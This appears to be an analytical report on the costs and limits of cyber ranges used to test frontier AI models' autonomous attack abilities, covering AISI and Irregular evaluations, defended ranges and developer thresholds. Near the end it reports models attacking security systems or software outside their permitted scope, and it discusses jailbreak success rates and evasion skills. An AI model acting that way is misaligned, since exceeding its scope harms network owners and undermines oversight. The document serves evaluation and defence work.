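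Reworking an old range looks cheaper than building a new one, because AISI can presumably keep most of Zero Energy's network when it makes the changes Mathur describes. If the five Pellworth designers spent two months on similar changes, the rework would cost £100,000. It would have to add about two and a half months of useful life to match the original build's value for money. Closing a loophole might add that much, or it might add nothing if the same models can solve the corrected version.

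FrontierCyber should be easier to replace gradually, because Irregular can add products a few at a time instead of rebuilding everything at once.

### What the models cost

Model use is the best-documented cost. The figures below use developers' prices for processing text and leave out the range itself and the staff.

| Test | Model | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow task, up to 50 million tokens | Models available in November 2025 | About $10 on average, at most $60 |
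| Irregular challenge, up to 1,000 turns | Models available in November 2025 | Under $1 to nearly $100 |
| AISI range, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| AISI range, 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| AISI range, 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| Zero Energy, median run | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| Zero Energy, median run | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |

AISI published the figures in the first two rows and the range costs for the Claude and open-weight models. The Zero Energy figures come from its technical report, as reported by Help Net Security. AISI calculated the open-weight costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran those models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount. The fastest Zero Energy run cost about $50, according to Engadget.

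Single runs are cheap, but a full evaluation needs many of them. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost $4,800 per model. Larger token budgets also get expensive quickly, because each further improvement in the success rates AISI measured costs roughly twice as much as the one before.

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should pay to test agents at a wide range of token budgets. Results at small budgets show what a poorly funded criminal could do, and those at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do. One long run can supply much of this data, because evaluators can check how far the agent had got after 10 million tokens, 30 million and so on. They can also reuse old runs. McFadyen and colleagues used records from earlier tests on The Last Ones in a new study of token budgets, but left them out of their analysis of feedback because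 AISI had not collected them under the same controlled conditions.

Once a range exists, running more attempts is usually a good use of money. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes 42 attempts per model, which at Zero Energy prices would cost about $7,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $18,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The larger sum is less than two months of one designer's time in the Pellworth example. For a team that has spent £250,000 on a range, stopping at ten attempts would save relatively little money on tokens, so it makes sense only if the team is short of time.

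### Testing before a release

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations across several models before a release, "often on a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours", according to Calcalist. In another Calcalist article, unnamed executives say that test runs sometimes last up to 72 hours.

The two statements can both be true, because a turnaround covers a whole job and a run is one attempt. But a 72-hour run can't fit into a 48-hour job, and in a 72-hour job it would leave no time to read the results. So either the longest runs belong to slower projects, or one article mixes up runs and turnarounds. The turnaround figure seems safer because it comes from an article based on an interview with Irregular's co-founder.

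Diario TI reports that AISI had slightly longer to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but the tests ended on 13 November and OpenAI launched the model in mid-November. Any warning from those tests would have reached OpenAI only days before the launch.

A deadline raises costs because evaluators have to do many runs at once. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would take three weeks on a single copy of the range. Finishing them within 72 hours would take 12 copies. A programme of 3,000 simulations averaging five hours each would need about 210 copies to meet the same deadline.

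Hosting is cheap if the team can switch those copies off between tests. At the illustrative rate of $4 an hour each, 12 copies left on for a 30-day month would cost about $35,000, compared with about $2,000 for the 12 GPT-6 Astra runs. The cost of specialists is harder to reduce. If an expert spent only an hour on each of 3,000 records, the review would take 375 working days and cost £187,500, most of the price of a new range. Finishing it in three days would take more than 100 people.

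Large programmes therefore have to automate much of the review. For teams with hundreds or thousands of runs, Ghanem recommends automatic graders that summarise where agents get stuck. Experts can then concentrate on the successes, suspected cheating and a random sample of the failures. However, a grader may miss something new in a run it marks as an ordinary failure, and a rushed team is unlikely to notice before the release.

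### Buying a range

Organisations that don't want to build a network can rent one. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range* (2026) describes a product with a catalogue of simulated attacks and licensed security tools, covering office and industrial networks. According to Help Net Security, Hack The Box advertises thousands of continuously updated targets. Neither announcement gives prices.

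Cyber Florida, the state's cybersecurity centre, chose to buy a training range rather than build one. The range's users are people, but its hosting needs are similar to those of a simulation for testing AI models. TechTarget's *Florida public sector training on SimSpace cyber range* attributes the decision to the upfront cost of hardware and software and the burden of maintaining them. Cyber Florida's staff knew which exercises the state needed but had no experience of running data centres. The centre considered about a dozen suppliers and chose SimSpace. Buying wasn't especially quick, since Cyber Florida began looking for ways to improve the state's cyber security in 2021 and the range opened in early 2023.

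The supplier of a simulation may also sell to the developer of the model being tested, as SpecterOps sells to both governments and AI companies. If a government tests a model on a ready-made scenario that the developer has already used for practice, the score may be too high. SpecterOps also says its scenarios have known completion paths, so they don't replace a range like Zero Energy. Renting makes most sense for hosting and for testing weaker models, while a government that wants to test the strongest models should pay for a private design.

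### What a solved range is still worth

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. Four publicly released models had already solved the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, so the range still separated stronger models from weaker ones after it had been solved.

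The institutes published this result a week after Kimi K3's release and four days before its weights were due to be released. Nobody could have built a new range in that time. An old range is valuable largely because it is ready to use. This matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them.

Zero Energy should become useful in the same way. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027. AISI can use Zero Energy to find out when that happens. If a range is used to test the best models for six months and then to track open-weight models for another six, the £250,000 in the Pellworth example comes to about £21,000 a month instead of £42,000.

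A solved range can also show how quickly attacks are getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's, although both models always succeeded. Evaluators also have to consider whether a model completes the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run on The Last Ones cost only $1.19, but the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is itself well behind the leaders. The useful figure is the cost per completed attack, which can't be calculated for a model that never finishes.

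The best use of a range that models can already solve may be to test defences. On a range that no model can solve, evaluators can't tell whether an extra defence helps, because the success rate is already zero. On Zero Energy, they could turn on one more control, such as monitoring with an automatic response, and run GPT-6.2 Astra another 12 times for about $2,000. Suppose it then succeeded in six runs instead of 12. If the control made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 70. Defenders could compare several products this way for much less than the cost of a new range.

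Irregular lists other uses for saturated tests, such as checking that an update hasn't made a model worse and measuring particular skills. These uses are a reason to keep an old range working after it has served its main purpose, but they wouldn't justify spending £250,000 on a new one.

### Making ranges more cheaply

The simplest way to save money is to share a range. If one organisation pays £250,000 to build a range and tests six models on it, the build cost is about £42,000 per model. If four organisations use it to test 24 models between them, that falls to about £10,400. The Kimi K3 test shows that two governments can share a range.

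Researchers can also share ranges publicly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total, so its average network is about the size of The Last Ones. It also includes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In June the leading models could not yet attack these targets reliably from start to finish. However, developers can train models on anything public, and a fault in a shared range affects every user, as Irregular's customers found. Institutes that share ranges privately avoid the training problem but still need to check their own copies for faults.

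Reusing parts of a simulation saves labour without revealing the scenario. AISI's free software package Inspect Cyber lets a researcher define a test in two files, one for the task and one for the machines it needs. According to AISI, this makes it easy to create variants with different instructions or tools and to check that a test is solvable. Variants help researchers find out why a model failed, but they are poor replacements for a range that models have already solved, because new instructions don't make the network harder. Reusing parts can also repeat an old mistake in every new range.

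*RangeFactory* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to turn separate vulnerable systems into multi-stage networks automatically. The agents attack each system and record what an attacker needs beforehand and gains from the attack. They then link systems so that the gains from one attack meet the requirements of the next, and test the finished chain from beginning to end. This produced 1,148 working ranges from 287 attack chains. If the project cost £250,000, as the Pellworth range did, each chain would cost less than £900.

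The comparison makes the generated ranges look better than they are. They use only published flaws, arranged in a single sequence, and run in containers, lightweight environments that share one operating system. A network like Zero Energy, with its three Windows forests, would be hard to reproduce that way. More seriously, a large set of ranges won't stay useful for longer than a small one if they are all about equally difficult, because a model that can solve one will soon solve most of the others.

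Generated ranges are more useful for other purposes. A large supply of new ones reduces the problem of memorised answers and gives evaluators enough tasks to compare models precisely. *RangeFactory* has shown that models struggle to extend an attack after the first break-in and take more steps on larger networks. It also produced 5,541 records of attempts with known outcomes, which could help both evaluators and developers who want to train better attackers.

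AI can also build a network from a written description. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system called ARCeR that does this, and concludes that automation can speed up the work but does not replace the experts who design the scenario. It warns that a generated range may be technically correct but contain little of substance. Using related models to build the range and take the test may cause another problem, because the tested model may find it easier to guess the builder's choices. A cautious team could let AI write the routine configuration, then have people choose the defences and check the result.

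These methods mostly reduce the cost of ordinary ranges. The expensive part of building a frontier range is finding a problem that the best models can't yet solve and making sure the network presents it correctly. There is less evidence that AI can do this work.

### Who can afford it

The founders of Irregular, a commercial evaluator, say in Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* that the company is profitable and has revenue of millions of dollars a year. Most of that revenue comes from AI developers such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and some comes from the British government and the European Union. In September 2025 the company announced $80 million of investment, led by the venture funds Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

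A firm of that size can afford several permanent teams like the one in the Pellworth example. But its founders said that fewer than 20 organisations worldwide were then interested in the problems it works on, so losing one large developer would hurt the firm. The investment gives Irregular some short-term protection, but investors expect growth, and for now much of it would have to come from the companies whose models it tests. Government contracts make it less dependent on those companies, though developers still provide most of its income.

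Government institutes don't have to please customers, so they can justify building a range that few people will pay for. They still need developers to give them models before release and switch off the safeguards. A university group could afford the model use for a dozen runs but probably not £600,000 a year for new ranges, so it will tend to work with open ranges and publicly available models. The group can do useful research this way, but it can't check a claim about how an unreleased model performs on a private range.

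Building a simulation is so expensive that only a few organisations can do frontier testing, but checking their results need not be expensive. AISI could let an outside team run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy on AISI's own machines, which would keep the range private. Twelve more runs would cost about $2,000 in model use, less than the cost of one designer for a week in the Pellworth example. The outside team would also need a few weeks to read the records, and permission from both AISI and OpenAI.

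## What a completed simulation shows about real attacks

An outside team could confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra solves the Zero Energy simulation, but rerunning it would not show what the model could do to a real company. That depends on how the company's network differs from the simulated one and on whether an attacker could get the model to help.

### What the ranges leave out

The simulation's most important omission is a security team that responds to attacks. Zero Energy had software that blocked harmful programs automatically, but nobody was watching the network, so it was easier to attack than an equally hardened company with a good security team. How much easier depends on how fast that team would react. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that defenders would be able to detect attacks like these, but that detection helps only if they act in time.

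The Zero Energy results give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would need to respond. A team that shut the attacker out within four hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, since the fastest took more than five. But if an attack began at six on a Friday evening and nobody read the alerts until nine on Monday morning, the model would have 63 hours, far more than its median run of 15.4 hours. A model trying to stay hidden would probably need longer.

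AISI's earlier ranges also didn't penalize models for being noticed, which again makes a test easier than a real attack, so the records can't show how quiet a model could be if it had a reason to hide. Irregular has a separate group of short tasks for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. It reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on these tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra reached 100% on the other two groups, network attacks and software flaws. Stealth therefore seems to be a weakness, and most published ranges don't test it.

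The lack of real users probably makes a range harder to attack. Nobody in Zero Energy can open a malicious attachment or reuse a stolen password. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, depend largely on people. Real staff also help defenders by reporting suspicious emails, but an attacker needs only one person to make a mistake.

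It is unknown whether cloud services are harder or easier to attack than a company's own servers. A cloud login provider may block an unusual login that a company's own server would accept, but one wrong setting can expose a lot of data. AISI had models look for such mistakes in a staging copy of its own cloud platform, and in two weeks the models helped its staff find several real ones. An outside attacker would presumably start with much less access than these models, which were working for the platform's owner.

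A larger, messier network gives an attacker more to exploit but also more to search through, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger at a particular company. Across many companies, messiness probably helps the attacker, who can leave the tidy networks and try others.

### Adding a defence

The simplest defence to add is automatic detection, which records suspicious activity and raises alerts without interfering. The same actions should trigger the same alerts, so the test stays repeatable, and evaluators can apply new detection rules to the records of old attempts. If the first serious alert comes in hour 2 and the agent finishes in hour 15, a team that responds within 12 hours would probably have stopped it. Evaluators should tell the agent that alerts count against it, because otherwise the test will measure its habits rather than its ability to hide.

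Evaluators can also script the response, so that the range acts a fixed time after an alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* gives blocking traffic, quarantining suspicious processes and revoking a user's access as examples of responses that AI can automate. A script is nearly as repeatable as detection alone, but an agent may work out its pattern, and the script won't investigate what else the attacker has touched.

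Evaluators should also penalise a scripted defence for false alarms. In a range without users, a script that disconnects every machine at the first odd event would look excellent, but at Pellworth it would stop the lorries. If the range included simulated staff doing ordinary work, evaluators could count how often a defence interrupts them.

Using human defenders is the most realistic option, but it makes tests the hardest to repeat. RAND argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours with two people on watch would take about 46 working days of staff time. At the earlier specialist rate of £500 a day, this would cost roughly £23,000, compared with about $2,000 for the model. The defenders would also learn the agent's methods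 between runs, so evaluators would need several teams or would have to mix in days without attacks.

A defending model can work as many hours as the attacking one and start each run with no memory of the last. But when the attacker's success rate falls, evaluators need to know whether the attacker was weaker or the defender stronger. They can find out by running every attacker against the same unchanged defender, then repeating the runs with the defender switched off. Defending models also make mistakes. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes one that changed passwords across a simulated company and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them, but overlooked a configuration detail. Because Alias Robotics promotes these agents commercially, its admission of the error is more persuasive than its praise for the defence.

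There are few results from defended ranges. In one set of experiments, AI agents imitating five known hacking groups attacked an enterprise network that had monitoring software and an AI defender. All ten attempts compromised at least two machines, and the most successful compromised 12. Booz Allen also ranked 18 models on a defended company network, and four of them took full control of it. These results show that some defences fail, but they don't measure how much a good defence helps.

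AISI has so far carried out only part of the plan for defended ranges it announced in April 2026. In July it said its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts. Zero Energy then added automatic protection but no responders. None of the posts AISI had listed by 25 November announced a result against live defenders.

### From one range to real harm

A warning about real attacks makes a series of claims, each harder to support than the one before.

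| Claim | Evidence so far | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can take over this range | 12 successes in 12 runs | A repeat without the router fault |
| It can take over similar networks | Successes on a few other ranges and on real products | Many hardened networks from different designers, with attempts from outside |
| It can beat defended organisations | A few tests with automated defences | Runs against skilled responders, and authorised tests on live networks |
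| Attackers will do serious harm with it | Some known campaigns | Tests of the public safeguards, trials with human attackers, and incident records |

For the second claim, the number of networks matters more than the number of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy show that it is reliable there, but Zero Energy is only one hardened network. Based on success on one network out of one, the model might be able to take over anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of similar networks. If it succeeded on ten different networks out of ten, the lower limit would rise to 69%. Once a model is reliable on one range, evaluators would learn more from testing it on a second range than from another dozen runs on the first.

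The third claim can be true even if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose it can break into 20% of companies like Pellworth, and in a quarter of those it reaches the records before anyone stops it. An attacker who tried 1,000 such companies would then succeed against 5% of them, or 50. Even if every attempt cost $168, the median cost on Zero Energy, the attacker would spend only $3,360 per victim. These rates are invented, but they show how a model that fails against most companies could still be a serious threat to a country.

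To do real harm, an attacker first has to get the model to cooperate. According to AISI, quoted by Mathur, an attacker would still have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would get through about 83% of the time. But a 15-hour campaign needs the model's cooperation throughout, not just for one answer, while OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring check for misuse.

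Those barriers are much weaker for open-weight models, since the developer can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computers. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* also reports that safety measures barely held back the open models AISI tested. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, citing AISI, put open-weight releases four to six months behind the frontier. By that estimate, open-weight models would match Astra, released in September 2026, between January and March 2027.

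The help a model gives a human attacker, usually called uplift, has to be tested separately. In RAND's first study, people had eight hours to work on puzzles with chatbots based on the best models of August 2025, and the AI made no statistically significant difference. RAND later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent built on Anthropic's models, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

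RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible for the puzzles, but RAND's own staff ran the agent, and the puzzles leave out much of what a criminal has to do, such as choosing targets, staying hidden and getting paid.

AISI didn't measure uplift on Zero Energy. A proper trial would randomly assign people to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as search engines, and would also run the model alone. The model alone succeeds every time there, so a human partner couldn't raise the success rate. The trial would have to measure time, cost or alerts instead, or use a harder range.

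Records of real attacks show that attackers use AI tools, which no range can show. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which a model carried out most of the intrusion work against roughly 30 organisations. The Straits Times mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. A success rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody outside the groups involved knows how many attempts failed.

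Completed simulations also don't show that most attackers need a model as inventive as Astra. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports the NCSC's view that states and criminals are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up familiar techniques than to find entirely new flaws. If so, attacking a weakly defended range such as The Last Ones may resemble the typical AI-assisted attack more closely than attacking Zero Energy does. Zero Energy is more relevant to organisations that have already fixed the familiar weaknesses.

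### How the main interpretations hold up

AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as a floor, which is reasonable for the models' underlying ability. It adds that the new behaviour it saw makes it think the models can do more than it has reported. But the results aren't a lower bound on success against real companies, because a responsive security team could push the success rate well below 100%, and nobody has measured by how much.

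Haigh separates these questions better in his assessment for the NCSC. He called the result a significant step up, but Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that it doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both limits follow from the design of the range. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement relies on the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves, which outsiders can't check, but it fits the results on both weak and hardened ranges.

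David Slater of Armadin was more dismissive of the tests, telling Axios in the summer of 2026 that they covered "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He said the field was very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He wanted longer attacks on realistic systems, and measurements of the effort and cost involved. Zero Energy has since supplied some of this, including a cost per run, but his criticism still holds for defended networks.

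Slater's remark was about measurement and shouldn't reassure anyone about the danger. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Not all of them necessarily suffered a break-in, but agents have already done harmful things in real environments, and the first evidence came from accidents rather than tests designed to detect such behaviour.

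Irregular's results suggest a different limit: models have expert skills but use them inconsistently over long operations. When Irregular introduced its scenario tests in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, models had mostly saturated its single-task tests but had not solved any of the scenarios. By September 2026, Astra had solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, or about 66% on those nine if it always failed the tenth.

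Zero Energy seems to contradict this, since the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs. The lack of defenders may explain the difference, because an agent with days to work and no penalty for mistakes can keep trying until something works. A model's inconsistency protects a company only if the first failure has consequences. A model that succeeds 59% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. But if Pellworth responds to the first failed attempt by changing its passwords and isolating the affected machine, the next two will be harder.

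### How the results affect decisions

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that most cyber thresholds describe a model that either gives significant help to people with little expertise or can carry out whole attacks by itself. The wording of the second kind of threshold matters a great deal when evaluators compare it with a result such as Zero Energy.

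| Threshold, as of January 2026 | What Zero Energy adds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (one of two ways to qualify) | Strong support, except that the agents skipped the break-in |
| OpenAI, Critical: devises and carries out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal (one of two ways to qualify) | Support for new strategies and hardened targets, but not for a complete attack from outside |
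| Meta, Cyber 1: automatically compromises a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, for example one that is fully patched | Partial support, because the network was small and its updates were out of date |

The terms "hardened" and "best practice" are open to interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, and advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive. If a range were built to a published standard, developers could state which controls the model had overcome.

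OpenAI didn't use Zero Energy to decide that Astra was Critical. It said in August that it couldn't rule out that level, and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, three months before AISI published its results. A model can also qualify as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI relied mainly on this condition, citing Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system. These are only two kinds of product, and the condition requires "many" systems, so the decision involved some caution as well as measurement. That seems sensible, because underestimating a model's ability could do far more damage than imposing safeguards too early.

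OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical level, but changed the conditions of its release. It delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards, initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop a task. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that users of GPT-6.2 Astra need separate vetting to access cyber functions. These conditions make the model's capabilities harder to use for harm but don't reduce them, so the conditions can be relied on only as far as there is evidence that the safeguards work.

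That evidence also has to cover harm that occurs without a malicious user. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated test, published after Astra's release, Astra attacked software outside its permitted scope. The tests differed, so both results can be correct. A developer that relied only on the OpenAI test would have been overconfident in Astra's behaviour when releasing it.

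Defenders can act before better ranges are available. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also told them to remove unnecessary internet exposure, fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrator accounts, monitor continuously and rehearse their response to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new, and most of it would be worth doing even if the newest models proved poor at evading security teams. The Zero Energy times suggest that Pellworth, with 200 employees and probably no night shift, should prioritise software that can isolate a machine overnight and alert someone on call.
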